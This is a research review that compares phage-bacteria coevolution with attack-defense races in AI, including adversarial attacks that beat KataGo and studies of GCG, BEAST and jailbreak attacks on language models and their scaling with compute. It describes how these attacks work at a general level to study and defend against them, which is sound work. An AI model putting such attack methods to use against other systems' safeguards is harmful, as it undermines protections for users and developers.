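Shaking a culture speeds up the arms race without clearly favoring either side. One might expect extra food to favor the bacteria, because resistance tends to handicap them less in rich broth.

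Forde, Thompson and colleagues (*Coevolution Drives Temporal Changes in Fitness and Diversity Across Environments*, 2008) grew *E. coli* with the phage T7 for 17 days, or more than 150 bacterial generations. Three chemostats had rich broth and two had a hundredth as much sugar. On the last day, the rich chemostats held about seven times as many bacteria as the poor ones but only about 1.4 times as many phages. Even so, phages that could infect the resistant bacteria had become more abundant in the rich chemostats and less abundant in the poor ones. Five chemostats are too few to settle which side gains more from extra food, but the phages clearly benefited too.

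Migration can also help both sides. In *Differential impact of simultaneous migration on coevolving hosts and parasites*, Morgan, Brockhurst and colleagues (2007) tested which side benefits more when both migrate. They let *P. fluorescens* and the phage phi-2 coevolve in 18 separate tubes, then used each tube to start six new ones, making 108 in all, which they arranged in groups of three. Every two days for 24 days, they took a fixed share of each tube in a group, mixed the three samples and returned them. They compared six rates of migration, from none to 50%, with six groups at each rate.

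Migration made the bacteria less resistant to the phages in their own tube, and a rate of 0.01% had about as much effect as 50%. The phages probably gained more because they had fewer variants to begin with. Their populations were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the bacteria's, and their genome is less than a hundredth as long. In an earlier experiment by Morgan, Gandon and Buckling, moving only phages between tubes made them better adapted to the bacteria in their own tube, while moving only bacteria made no detectable difference. Both results fit evolutionary theory, which predicts that an equal increase in variation tends to help the side that had less.

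Against bacteria from all six migration rates, the phages did better as migration rose to about 1%, then leveled off. The bacteria's resistance to phages from all six rates peaked at 1% and was lower at 10% and 50%. Morgan and colleagues suggest that bacteria with broader resistance than they currently need can build up in isolated tubes. These bacteria grow more slowly, so heavy migration lets faster-growing bacteria with just enough resistance crowd them out in every tube. Too much migration can therefore eliminate variants that the population would have needed later. The experiment covers only the early, escalating part of the race, and the pattern could differ once escalation stops.

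### Training phages in advance

Doctors sometimes treat infections with phages when antibiotics fail, but the bacteria can quickly become resistant. One remedy is to train the phages first by letting them evolve against the target bacteria for weeks, which is the attacker's equivalent of adversarial training.

In *Coevolutionary phage training leads to greater bacterial suppression* (2021), phage lambda that had coevolved with *E. coli* for 28 days reduced the number of bacteria about a thousandfold and sustained this three to eight times as long as its untrained ancestor did. Borin, Lee and colleagues (2022) reported in *Comparison of bacterial suppression by phage cocktails* that the trained phage delayed resistance by 14 days or more compared with the ancestor.

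The trained phage had improved in several ways that reinforced one another. Mutations that gave the bacteria some resistance to it were about 100 times rarer than those that worked against its ancestor, and complete resistance took several mutations instead of one. The mutations also put the bacteria at a greater disadvantage, and the trained phage was better at controlling the resistant bacteria. One improvement, which doubled the phage's fitness, was a gene it picked up from the remains of an old virus in the bacterium's genome.

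The bacteria in the final test had not been trained, so these figures measure how much a month of one-sided training helped the phages. They don't show that phages would gain an advantage if both sides had an extra month.

Part of the trained phage's advantage came from being able to use a second receptor, OmpF, as well as the original one, LamB. Borin and colleagues tested whether that was the whole explanation. They compared three treatments that could each use both receptors:

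- a cocktail of two specialist phages, one for each receptor
- an early generalist, which had gained the use of both receptors after 8 days of coevolution
- a trained generalist, from the same population after another 20 days.

The cocktail, tested in 11 flasks, and the early generalist, tested in 10, did about equally well. On average, both kept the number of bacteria about a hundredfold lower for four days. In a separate comparison, the trained generalist did significantly better than the cocktail for 15 days and wiped out the bacteria in three of its five flasks.

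In all six of the cocktail flasks in that comparison, the bacteria became highly resistant to both specialists within a day. The specialists attached to different receptors but relied on the same route into the cell, so mutations in *manXYZ*, the group of genes that includes *manY* and *manZ*, protected the bacteria against both. The trained generalist had evolved a way around this defense during its extra 20 days. By the end of the experiment, the surviving specialists had evolved one too, so training only gave the generalist a head start.

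The results of training also depend on whether the opponent can adapt. In *Evolutionary and co-evolutionary phage training approaches enhance bacterial suppression*, Ngiam, Weynberg and Guo (2024) trained a phage that infects the bacterium *Klebsiella pneumoniae* for 30 days. They gave the phages in three cultures a fresh supply of the original bacteria every day, and in three other cultures they let the bacteria evolve too.

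Both methods made the phages better at suppressing bacteria. Phages trained on the fixed host suppressed bacteria for 12 hours instead of 6. The coevolved phages killed only some of the bacteria in the first 6 hours but suppressed them completely for the rest of the 24-hour test. The methods differed more in whether the surviving bacteria were resistant. In a later test against the phages they had survived, six of ten bacteria resisted the phages trained longest on the fixed host, while none of ten resisted the phages that had coevolved longest.

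This suggests that an attacker prepares better against an opponent that adapts in response, but the evidence comes from one phage and one bacterium. The coevolved phages also weren't better in every test. When the researchers separately mixed one purified phage of each kind with the original phage, the mixture containing the coevolved phage suppressed bacteria for about 6 hours, compared with about 12 for the other mixture.

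Lahoud, Labador and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Evolutionary Steering and Coevolutionary Phage Training to Generate Predictable Phage-Antibiotic Synergy*, trained the phage lambda in the presence of the antibiotic erythromycin, at a dose too low to kill the bacteria. The phages evolved to use a second receptor, OmpF, in 10 of 12 populations with the drug and 5 of 12 without it. In a smaller first round, they did so in 3 of 6 and 1 of 6. Phages trained with the drug suppressed bacteria better on average because more of them could use OmpF, and their advantage was no larger when the final test included the drug.

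Erythromycin seems to have helped lambda by limiting one of the bacteria's defenses, the *manXYZ* mutations that can keep lambda from evolving to use OmpF. These mutations were much rarer in the bacteria that evolved with the drug. Lahoud and colleagues could not find out why, and preliminary training with another antibiotic, rifampicin, gave inconsistent results. Extra pressure on the defender helped the attacker in this experiment, but no one could have reliably predicted that it would.

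Training a phage can also leave the bacteria that resist it with new weaknesses. Bacteria that had become resistant to trained lambda were more sensitive to two of seven antibiotics than either the original bacteria or bacteria resistant to the untrained phage. The mutations had damaged the outer membrane, which normally keeps out large, water-repelling drugs. From this, Lahoud and colleagues predicted the same weakness to two more antibiotics, and found it in both cases. But they also note that bacteria eventually escape even well-trained phages, and that a phage trained on one patient's bacteria may not work on another's.

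### Making the defender change several things at once

Zhang and Buckling (2012), in *Phages limit the evolution of bacterial antibiotic resistance in experimental microcosms*, exposed *P. fluorescens* to the phage phi-2, the antibiotic kanamycin or both. They used 24 populations for each treatment and transferred 1% of each culture to fresh broth every two days, 12 times in all. A population that failed to become resistant would be diluted away. They repeated the experiment with a mutator, a strain whose broken DNA-repair gene gives it a much higher mutation rate.

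| Treatment | Normal populations surviving | Mutator populations surviving |
|---|---|---|
| Phage | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Antibiotic | 12 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Both | 1 of 24 | 24 of 24 |

The phage alone didn't eliminate any populations, so if the separate effects simply added up, about 12 populations would have survived both treatments. The mutation rates explain why only one did. In normal bacteria, about one cell in 10 million (10⁻⁷) per generation becomes resistant to the phage, and about the same number become resistant to the antibiotic. No single mutation seems to protect against both. A full culture has a little over 100 million cells (10⁸), so it produces roughly ten new mutants of each kind per generation. The chance of both mutations in one cell is about 10⁻¹⁴, so a double mutant would appear about once in a million generations, and the experiment lasted only about 80 generations.

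The mutator develops resistance to the antibiotic at a rate of about 10⁻⁶ and to the phage at a rate of about 10⁻³. The chance of both is 10⁻⁹, so a double mutant appears about every ten generations. Double mutants are 100,000 times as common because the two rates increase by factors of ten and ten thousand, which multiply.

Requiring several changes at once is therefore very effective against an opponent that can't search much, but more searching quickly reduces this advantage. If an opponent needs k independent changes and becomes ten times as likely to find each one, it becomes 10ᵏ times as likely to find them all. For an AI developer with three independent filters, the share of attacks that get through would rise a thousandfold. A fourth filter that stops 99.9% of the remaining attacks would restore the original protection if its mistakes are also independent.

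An opponent can also get past a combined defense by making the necessary changes one at a time. When Zhang and Buckling added bacteria from untreated cultures at each transfer, the number of populations that survived the antibiotic alone rose from 12 to 22, but survival under the antibiotic and phage together didn't change. Adding bacteria from cultures that already contained the phage greatly increased survival under the combined treatment. Many of these bacteria were probably already resistant to the phage and needed only one more mutation. Layered defenses have the same weakness if an attacker can practice against one layer somewhere else.

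A high mutation rate can save a population in an emergency but weaken it in a long contest, because most mutations are useless or harmful. All the mutator populations survived, but they ended up less fit than their ancestor, especially those that had faced the antibiotic. *Factors Affecting Phage–Bacteria Coevolution Dynamics* (Jdeed, Kravchuk and Tikunova, 2025) describes an experiment in which *P. fluorescens* populations with more harmful mutations were less resistant to phages from the same point in the experiment, and the arms race ran more slowly.

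Facing two phages can be similar for bacteria to facing a phage and an antibiotic. In *Greater Phage Genotypic Diversity Constrains Arms-Race Coevolution*, Castledine, Sierocinski and colleagues (2022) grew *P. fluorescens* for 12 days with one of two closely related phages or with both, using 12 cultures per treatment. With one phage, both sides kept improving. With two, the phages kept improving but the bacteria stopped after the first four days. Mutations that protected the bacteria from one phage often didn't protect them from the other. Only about half of the bacteria resistant to the first phage could also resist the second, and those resistant to the second were still vulnerable to the first.

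The trend favored the phages, but the bacteria were still far ahead. Averaged over the experiment, about 91% of the bacteria that had faced both phages were resistant to phages from the same time point. Twelve days is too short to tell whether the phages would have caught up.

Stuart and Meyer (2026), in *Sequential Phage Delivery Can Outperform Cocktails by Delaying Cross-Resistance Evolution*, treated *E. coli* with trained lambda and an unrelated phage, T2. Using the two phages in turn suppressed the bacteria more than using them together, but only when T2 came first. Starting with lambda quickly selected for bacteria that could resist both. As with the cocktail of lambda specialists, a second phage added little once a single change protected the bacteria against both.

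### When the defenders differ from one another

CRISPR, an immune system found in many bacteria, reverses the usual asymmetry between bacteria and phages. A bacterium copies a short piece of a phage's DNA into its own genome, then cuts up any invading DNA that matches it. A phage can escape by changing just one letter in the matching piece.

But CRISPR can also drive phages extinct. In *The diversity-generating benefits of a prokaryotic adaptive immune system*, van Houte, Ekroth and colleagues (2016) grew a phage with the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. In six cultures where the bacteria had a working CRISPR system, the phages were extinct within five days. In six cultures where the system was disabled, the phages survived all 30 days of the experiment.

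The researchers suspected that the phages died out because different bacteria had copied different pieces of the phages' DNA. To test this, they grew 48 immune strains with the phage, either separately or in equal mixtures of 6, 12, 24 or all 48. They included each strain equally often at every level of diversity. When the strains grew separately, phages that could overcome the immunity appeared within two days in 43 of the 48 cultures. Such phages became less common as diversity increased, and none appeared in the six cultures with 24 strains or the six with 48.

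Diversity hurts the phages in two ways. First, a phage that has escaped one strain's immunity is still destroyed when it enters a bacterium of another strain. Suppose, for illustration, that each successful infection releases 40 new phages. With 6 equally common strains, an average of 6 or 7 of them would find a bacterium they could infect, so the phages would multiply. With 48 strains, fewer than one would, and the phages would die out. Second, a shrinking phage population produces fewer new mutants just when it needs several escape mutations at once. In simulations in *Epidemiological and evolutionary consequences of different types of CRISPR-Cas systems* (2022), phages were likely to die out only above a threshold of diversity.

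Mixing strains also makes it more likely that a culture will include one that the phage can't beat, but this doesn't fully explain the benefit. In competition with bacteria that used a different defense, the mixtures did better than their best single strain did alone. Mixing made the population much harder to attack without strengthening any individual bacterium's immunity.

Variety among AI systems might help defenders for a similar reason, since a jailbreak that works on one widely used model works on every service built on it. But diversity would probably slow attackers without stopping them. Part of CRISPR's protection comes from destroying phages that fail, while someone whose jailbreak fails on one chatbot can usually try the next.

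The protection can also disappear if the bacteria switch to another defense. Chevallereau, Meaden and colleagues (2019), in *The effect of bacterial mutation rate on the evolution of CRISPR-Cas*, repeated the race with six cultures each of normal and mutator strains of *P. aeruginosa*. The normal bacteria mostly relied on CRISPR, and their phages died out by day 6. Nearly all the mutators changed the surface structure that the phage attaches to, and their phages survived longer. These surface changes were already about 30 times as common in the mutators before they were exposed to phage, so bacteria with the changes took over before bacteria using CRISPR could.

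The higher mutation rate gave the bacteria a working defense sooner, but that defense, an altered surface, was worse than CRISPR at eliminating phages. CRISPR destroys phages that enter the cell, whereas phages that can't attach remain in the broth until the next dilution. Some bacteria with altered surfaces also remain partly vulnerable, so phages can still reproduce in them.

Even normal bacteria may not keep their CRISPR immunity. In a 30-day experiment described in *CRISPR-Cas in Pseudomonas aeruginosa provides transient population-level immunity against high phage exposures* (2024), bacteria with surface changes sometimes invaded a population that had acquired diverse CRISPR immunity, and that diversity then declined. This depended on how many phages the researchers added at the start and how often they added more.

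Some phages carry an anti-CRISPR gene, whose product disables the immune system no matter which pieces of DNA the bacterium has copied. When van Houte and colleagues gave their phage such a gene, it survived at every level of diversity, and a mixture of 48 strains was no better protected than a single strain. They suggest that phages evolved these genes because diverse immunity made it hard to escape by changing one letter of DNA at a time.

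## Coevolution in computer programs, game players and language models

Computer scientists can run arms races in software, where a generation may take less than a second and the computer can record every contest. A competitive coevolutionary algorithm maintains two populations, such as attacks and defenses, and repeats four steps.

1. Match members of one population against members of the other.
2. Score each member by how well it did against its opponents.
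3. Remove the lowest scorers from each population.
4. Copy the rest with random changes, often combining parts of two parents.

Coevolution scores each competitor against opponents that are also evolving, whereas ordinary simulated evolution uses a fixed test. A defense that scored well in one generation can therefore score badly in the next without having changed.

### Sorting networks and their parasites

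An early example is Hillis (1990), *Co-Evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, which searched for short sorting networks. A sorting network puts a list in order through a fixed sequence of comparisons, each of which swaps the items in two positions if they are in the wrong order. For lists of 16 numbers, people had reduced the shortest known network from 65 comparisons in 1962 to 60 in 1969.

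Hillis evolved 65,536 networks at a time for up to 5,000 generations. Each started with the 32 opening comparisons that most of the best known networks share. The computer scored each network on a random sample of lists and let the best half reproduce. The best result had 65 comparisons, no better than the record from 1962. Populations got stuck on decent designs that had to get worse before they could improve. Most of the test lists also became so easy that good networks scored as well as slightly better ones.

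He then let the tests evolve too. Each "parasite" was a set of 10 to 20 lists, and it scored a point for every list its opponent failed to sort. The best network now had 61 comparisons, one more than the record. Whenever a flawed design became common, parasites that exposed the flaw multiplied, so the design couldn't stay dominant. Populations with fixed tests tended to get stuck after a few hundred generations, while those with parasites were still changing after tens of thousands. Using parasites also took less computing per generation, because a few well-chosen tests were enough.

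Better attackers therefore produced better defenders, and the defenders could also win outright. There are only 65,536 lists of zeros and ones of length 16, and a network that sorts them all will sort any list of that length. Such a network has reached saturation, and no parasite can evolve to beat it.

### How these races go wrong

Some software races cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors or fluctuating selection in biology. Each new strategy beats the one before it, but the population eventually returns to a strategy it had abandoned.

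Others stop because of disengagement, in which one side wins every contest. All the losers then score zero, so selection can't favor a near miss over a hopeless attempt. The winners also all score the same, so selection can't favor the better ones. *Learning lessons from the common cold* (2002) proposes making the parasites less virulent. For example, a parasite might get full marks for beating 75% of its opponents and fewer for beating all of them. This helped in a simple model, and tests on sorting networks suggested that it could help with practical problems. A developer can use this method on its own attacking model to keep a defender learning, but not on real attackers.

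A population can also lose its defense against an attack that has disappeared, because nothing selects for keeping that defense. The attack may then work again if it returns.

The usual remedy for cycling and forgetting is to save past winners in an archive and keep testing new candidates against them. As the archive grows, each candidate needs more contests, and each new opponent has less influence on the candidate's score. If all opponents count equally, the newest one determines 10% of the score in an archive of ten but 1% in an archive of a hundred. An archive also can't prepare a defender for a type of attack that nobody has found yet.

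More variation can make a search less effective. In *Analysis of a Pairwise Dominance Coevolutionary Algorithm And DefendIt*, Lehre, Hevia Fajardo and colleagues (2023) studied a game in which an attacker and a defender, each with a budget, compete for control of ten resources, such as devices on a network, over 40 time steps. Each strategy consists of 400 choices about whether to make a move. They cite a proof that their algorithm has an error threshold, a mutation rate above which changes destroy good strategies faster than selection can preserve them. If a copied strategy differs from its parent in more than about 0.7 choices on average, the time needed to find any sufficiently small set of good strategies grows exponentially with the number of choices.

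### Programs that try to crash each other

In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) tested the archive remedy on programs written by a language model, GPT-4.1 mini. The programs, called warriors, play Core War, a 1984 game in which each tries to crash the others and be the last one running. They share a small simulated memory, typically of 8,000 cells, which holds both instructions and data, so a warrior can overwrite its opponents or itself.

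The researchers first evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 warriors written by people. For 96% of the human-written warriors, at least one evolved warrior could win or tie. But the average evolved warrior won or tied against only 28% of them, so most were specialized to beat one opponent.

They then ran longer races from 96 different starting points. In every round, the language model evolved a new warrior against the winners of earlier rounds, which stayed unchanged. As the rounds went on, the new warriors beat or tied a growing share of 317 human-written warriors that they hadn't trained against. One of the new warriors beat 80% of them.

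This improvement occurred whether warriors trained against only the latest winner or against as many as ten past winners. Training against ten reduced the number of rock-paper-scissors cycles by 77%. A race can therefore make progress even while it cycles.

Warriors from separate races also came to behave more alike, although their code remained just as varied. The trend was weak, and the researchers could detect it only by combining data from many races. They estimate that complete convergence would take an exponential number of rounds.

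Variety within each race mattered too. The search kept the best warrior of each behavioral type, even if it was poor overall, because it might lead to a better one. When the researchers kept only the single best warrior, performance fell, especially in later rounds. Similarly, in the race between phage lambda and *E. coli*, some later leaders descended from lineages that had long been rare.

Core War can't show whether more effort favors attack or defense, because every warrior both attacks and defends. It does show that abilities learned against a small set of opponents can carry over to new ones. However, nobody revised the human-written warriors to exploit the evolved warriors' weaknesses.

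### How a weak player beat a superhuman one

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board and capture the opponent's stones by surrounding them. KataGo, a free Go program, learned mostly by playing itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and the program then searches ahead from the most promising moves. The amount of searching is measured in visits, and about 64 per move are enough for superhuman play.

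*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attacker trained only to beat KataGo. It trained against a frozen copy of KataGo, whose network it could query but whose weights it couldn't see. It learned to get KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones, which KataGo wrongly evaluated as safe, and then captured the ring. It won 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 search visits per move and 72% when KataGo used ten million. One of the researchers learned the method and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

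The attacker is otherwise a poor Go player. It beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs can beat the attacker, which makes another rock-paper-scissors cycle. KataGo became extremely strong against ordinary opponents by playing itself, but rings seldom appeared in those self-play games.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues then examined three defenses in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). They expected Go to be a favorable case for defense because the programs are very strong, the rules allow an attacker few kinds of action, and any beginner can learn to defend a ring.

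KataGo's developer had already tried the simplest defense, which was to start a small share of the program's practice games (0.08% at first, later a few tenths of a percent) from hand-made positions containing rings. According to the website *Adversarial policies in Go*, the May 2023 version beat the original attacker in 94% of 2,000 games, even without reading ahead.

Tseng and colleagues also ran nine rounds of training in which KataGo and an attacker took turns improving. KataGo played 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. For the remaining defense, the researchers trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo's convolutional network mainly combined information from neighboring points, and some people suspected that this was why it misjudged large rings. The new program reached the level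 of top human players when given 32,768 visits per move.

New attackers beat all three. The table gives their training compute as a share of the defended program's.

| Program | Visits per move | Attacker's compute | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original KataGo | 4,096 | 10% | 97% |
| Original KataGo | 10 million | 10% | 72% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | 512 | 6% | 91% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | 4,096 | 9% | 75% |
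| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 9% | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | 512 | 5% | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | 4,096 | 26% | 59% |
| Nine rounds of training | 65,536 | 26% | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 467% | 78% |

The 467% figure is misleading because the transformer was a small project that used only 563 GPU-days (days of work by one graphics chip), while its attacker started from the original one, which had already used about 2,200. Adapting that attacker took roughly another 400 GPU-days, about 73% of the transformer's total. Even without adaptation, the original attacker won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits.

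Nearly all the successful attackers still used rings, in different sizes and arrangements. The exception, which won 91% of its games in the December 2023 row, got KataGo to give away two stones in a situation where a rule against repeating positions prevented KataGo from recovering. A person could easily avoid either mistake.

### Who gained from nine rounds of training?

Tseng and colleagues matched the programs and attackers from every round against one another, which amounts to a full time-shift test. With at least 16 visits per move, each new version of KataGo could usually beat all the earlier attackers. Its training data still contained games from every earlier round, which served as an archive. The attackers' training data had no such archive, but new attackers could usually beat the earlier versions of KataGo as well.

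By biologists' standards, this was an arms race in which both sides improved. But KataGo's resistance carried over only partly to attackers from outside the training loop. Two such attackers, trained against the final version, won 81% and 91% of their games at 512 visits. The first won only 4% at 4,096 visits, and the second also failed when KataGo read further ahead. The original attacker had still won almost every game at that level.

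The original KataGo used about 21,700 GPU-days of compute, and the nine rounds raised the total to about 28,300, an increase of 30%. The original attacker used about 2,200 GPU-days and won 97% of games at 4,096 visits. The ninth-round attacker used about 7,300, more than three times as much, and won 59%. The attacker was still ahead, but its compute had risen from roughly 10% of the defender's total to roughly 26%.

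This comparison has two weaknesses. First, the 7,300 GPU-days include every earlier attacker in the series, and the same result may be possible with less compute. Second, most of KataGo's compute went to learning Go, not to defense. If we count only the 6,600 GPU-days added by the nine rounds as defense, the new attacker listed at 5% of KataGo's compute used about 21% as much compute as the defense.

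Those rounds also made KataGo weaker in ordinary games, where the original version beat the defended one 66% of the time with both at 4,096 visits. Robustness and skill don't have to conflict in Go, since a perfect player would have both.

Finding the attacks took 18 times as much compute as training KataGo to resist them. Tseng and colleagues conclude that attackers have the advantage in Go, but they think a defender might win by training against a large enough collection of attacks. Methods that find attacks with less compute would help build that collection, though real attackers could use them too. Which side gained more would depend on how many different attacks remained and how many each round of training blocked.

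### Later attempts at a fix

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested a network that alternates convolutional layers with transformer layers. The original attacker succeeded in 24% of games against this network, compared with 70% against a purely convolutional one. Each network played 720 games, 30 from each of 24 openings that already contained a ring, according to an earlier version of the paper, *ResTNet* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024). Both networks had learned from human games rather than from self-play.

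That is a clear improvement over a similar network, but the test used an existing attacker. KataGo's hand-made positions had done even better against the same attacker, but new attackers still beat the program. To find out how robust the mixed network is, someone would have to train an attacker against it.

KataGo's creator, David Wu, said in a Go Magic interview (*David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*) that the program now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong, but he still considers the underlying problem unsolved. Rings can differ in size, in the number of empty points around them, and in how they interact with other groups, and these features combine in too many ways to cover by hand. People can usually learn the idea from a few examples, while a neural network seems to need examples of most of the combinations.

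KataGo has since released transformer networks of its own. AI Sensei, a Go analysis service, announces in *Transformers are here* that they make the analysis significantly stronger and reduce misreadings in complicated fights. These improvements alone are weak evidence that the networks can handle an attacker, since KataGo was already superhuman when the first attacker beat it.

### Training attackers and defenders together

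Developers can train both sides at once, so that each always faces a current opponent. The simplest arrangement is a zero-sum game, in which the attacker's reward is the defender's loss. *Keep on Going* (2025), a paper on humanoid robots, warns that an attacker trained this way may stop improving. If that happens, the defender learns to resist one weak attacker very well but remains vulnerable to others. The researchers instead rewarded the attacker separately for making the robot fail in unsafe ways, as well as for reducing the robot's reward.

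A defense can also look strong because its testers tried too few attackers to find the ones that work. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) tests six defenses for agents trained by reinforcement learning. The researchers trained attackers with 432 settings of a single method, and the settings that worked best against one defense often failed against another. They therefore tested each agent against 2,328 attackers made with three methods, whereas the earlier studies they cite used between 30 and 216.

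The same concern applies to language models. Kumar and colleagues mention a 2025 project by Dharna, Lu and Clune in which language models wrote strategies for both sides of a pursuit game and a red-teaming game. At OpenAI, Wallace and colleagues trained attackers that improved against nearly every saved defender. But both sides came from the same training process, so the comparison measures progress only within that process. It can't show how the defenders would do against a separately trained attacker, a test that KataGo only partly passed.

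A defender might also adapt during an attack. Tseng and colleagues suggest updating a Go program as its attackers learn. This could matter a lot for black-box systems, where the attacker sees only the system's answers and has to send many queries to find a weakness. A defender that recognizes the search can refuse to answer or give less informative answers. But if it always reacts in the same way, the attacker can learn to make its queries look ordinary, so the defender has to keep changing its reactions too.

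### From simulated races to real ones

Researchers can repeat simulated races, as they can with phages, and they also know how much computing each side used. They can therefore estimate how much computing an attack takes instead of just counting successes.

Simulations have fixed rules. In Go, for example, an attacker can only place stones or pass, whereas an attacker in the real world could steal the developer's password or bribe an employee. Real-world defenders also have more options, such as removing a feature or requiring a person to approve certain actions.

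Attackers also differ in their access to the target. Tseng and colleagues' attackers could query a frozen opponent's network at will and play as many practice games against it as their compute allowed. Someone attacking a commercial chatbot may lose the account after a few suspicious requests or find that the company has changed the model overnight. An attacker who can download the model avoids both problems and can practice for as long as the computing budget lasts, much as the attackers in Go did.

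## How attack and defense scale with training compute and model size

The Go experiments compared a few attackers and defenders at a few levels of compute. To find out which side gains an advantage as both use more compute, researchers have to train many models of different sizes and attack each with different amounts of compute. They began with image classifiers, varying only the defender's side, and later varied both sides with language models.

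### Image classifiers

CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as cats and trucks. In the standard test, an attacker may change each color value by up to 8 steps out of 255, which usually leaves the picture looking the same to a person. Models label the unaltered photographs almost perfectly. Under attack, however, the best accuracy rose only from 44% to 71% in about six years, as Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) noted in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*. They trained 320 classifiers on attacked images and fitted a curve to the best results at each level of compute:

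accuracy under attack = constant × (training compute)^0.01.

With an exponent that small, ten times as much compute raises an accuracy of 65% to about 66.5%.

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) used compute more efficiently and reached 74% accuracy on attacked pictures. They predicted that accuracy would level off near 90%, about what people scored on the same task, and that training a model to match people would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips then available. In roughly a tenth of the pictures, the attack had changed the image so much that the original label no longer fit, which more training cannot fix.

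Size seems to help more against attacks that aren't tuned to the model. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 existing models on photographs altered, for example, by overlaying a geometric pattern. Attacks succeeded about 13 percentage points less often on models ten times as large, and about 3 points less often on models with ten times as much training data. The larger models also tended to have more data, so the two effects are hard to separate. All three studies kept the test attacks fixed while the defenses grew, so none measured the balance between attackers and defenders.

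### A study that varied both budgets

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* covers two families of language models, Pythia (from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (from 0.5 to 14 billion). Pythia models are weak by current standards, but their developers trained every size on the same data, which makes them useful for isolating the effect of size.

The researchers turned the models into classifiers for six tasks: deciding whether an email is spam, whether a movie review is positive, which of two AI replies is more helpful, which is more harmless, whether two passwords match, and which of two words is longer. Each of these tasks has only two possible answers, so it is clear whether an attack worked. In a seventh task, chat versions of Qwen2.5 had to refuse harmful questions, and another model judged whether they had. The attack success rate counts only the examples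 that a model got right before the attack.

The study used three attacks, each of which adds tokens to the end of the text.

- RandomToken tries ten random tokens at a time until some work or the budget runs out.
- Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) starts with ten arbitrary tokens. At each step it uses the model's gradients to shortlist replacements, tests 128 of them and keeps the best. It therefore needs access to the model's weights.
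- BEAST builds a string of 25 tokens one at a time and keeps the seven most promising versions as it goes.

The results are usually gibberish. One that GCG produced for a genuine email begins "honesty debtors rheumatoid stick wretched".

### Size alone is a poor defense

Before any adversarial training, larger models were sometimes harder to attack and sometimes not. On movie reviews, the GCG attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, one model was easier to attack than another, even though it had more than 50 times as many parameters. On word length, size made no visible difference. On refusing harmful questions, larger models were harder to attack, but those models had already had safety training.

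Recent tests also suggest that a model's size doesn't reliably predict its vulnerability to attack. In *JailBound* (2026), the most vulnerable models in the Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5 and Gemma families were the middle-sized ones, with 14, 9 and 12 billion parameters respectively. The *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) reports that attacks succeeded 62% of the time against a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters, but 31% of the time against a Llama model with 3 billion. In a public contest to attack 13 models with prompt injections, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), robustness depended more on a model's family and training method than on its general ability.

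Attack compute had a much more regular effect. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, attack success rose smoothly with the compute spent, roughly according to

successes ÷ failures = constant × (attack compute)^a.

If the exponent a were 0.5, an attacker who used four times as much compute would double the odds of success. That would raise a success rate of 1% to about 2%, or a rate of 50% to about 67%. The exponent was usually lower for larger models, so extra compute raised the odds of success less against them, with exceptions such as the BEAST attack on the spam task.

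### Training on attacks

The researchers then trained the classifiers to resist, in a loop with four steps.

1. Attack 200 training examples, using the model as it currently stands, and add the results to a pool.
2. Draw 1,000 examples from the pool and from unaltered text. At most 800 come from the pool, with a preference for recent attacks and those that the model handles worst.
3. Train the model on these 1,000 examples.
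4. Save a copy, make the attack stronger and start again.

In the GCG version, the number of attack steps per example grew from 8 to 64. The smallest models went through 60 rounds and the largest only 5, to keep total compute similar. The pool keeps old attacks available for training, like the archives in competitive coevolution.

On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds cut it to below 5% for models of every size. The classifiers generally stayed as accurate as before on ordinary text, whereas KataGo had become weaker at ordinary Go after its adversarial training. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but they needed more compute in total because each round takes more compute.

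On the spam task, adversarial training with 0.001% of the compute used for pretraining (the initial training on general text) cut the success rate of attacks at one strength from 50% to under 10%. But the success rate against the adversarially trained models still rose smoothly with more attack compute.

### Why attackers gain at every size but could fall behind

To compare the two sides, the researchers plotted the compute that GCG needed for a 2% success rate against the compute spent on adversarial training. On logarithmic scales the trends were close to straight lines, which correspond to

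attack compute needed = c × (defense compute)^s,

where s is the slope of the line and c sets its height. At a slope of 1, a defender who doubles spending forces the attacker to double too. Every model size had a slope below 1, so the attacker could keep the same success rate by less than doubling. With a slope of 0.5, chosen for illustration, doubling the defense raises the attacker's bill by only 41%, since 2^0.5 is about 1.41. To double the attacker's bill, the defender has to spend four times as much.

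But a developer can also train a larger model, and the lines for larger models were higher. The table uses invented numbers to show how this could reverse the result. The slope is 0.5 at every size, but each tenfold increase in size doubles the compute an attacker needs to overcome a given amount of defense.

| Model | Defender spends | Attacker needs | Price per unit of defense |
|---|---|---|---|
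| Small | 100 | 10 | 0.10 |
| Small | 200 | 14 | 0.07 |
| 10 times larger | 1,000 | 200 | 0.20 |
| 10 times larger | 2,000 | 283 | 0.14 |
| 100 times larger | 10,000 | 4,000 | 0.40 |
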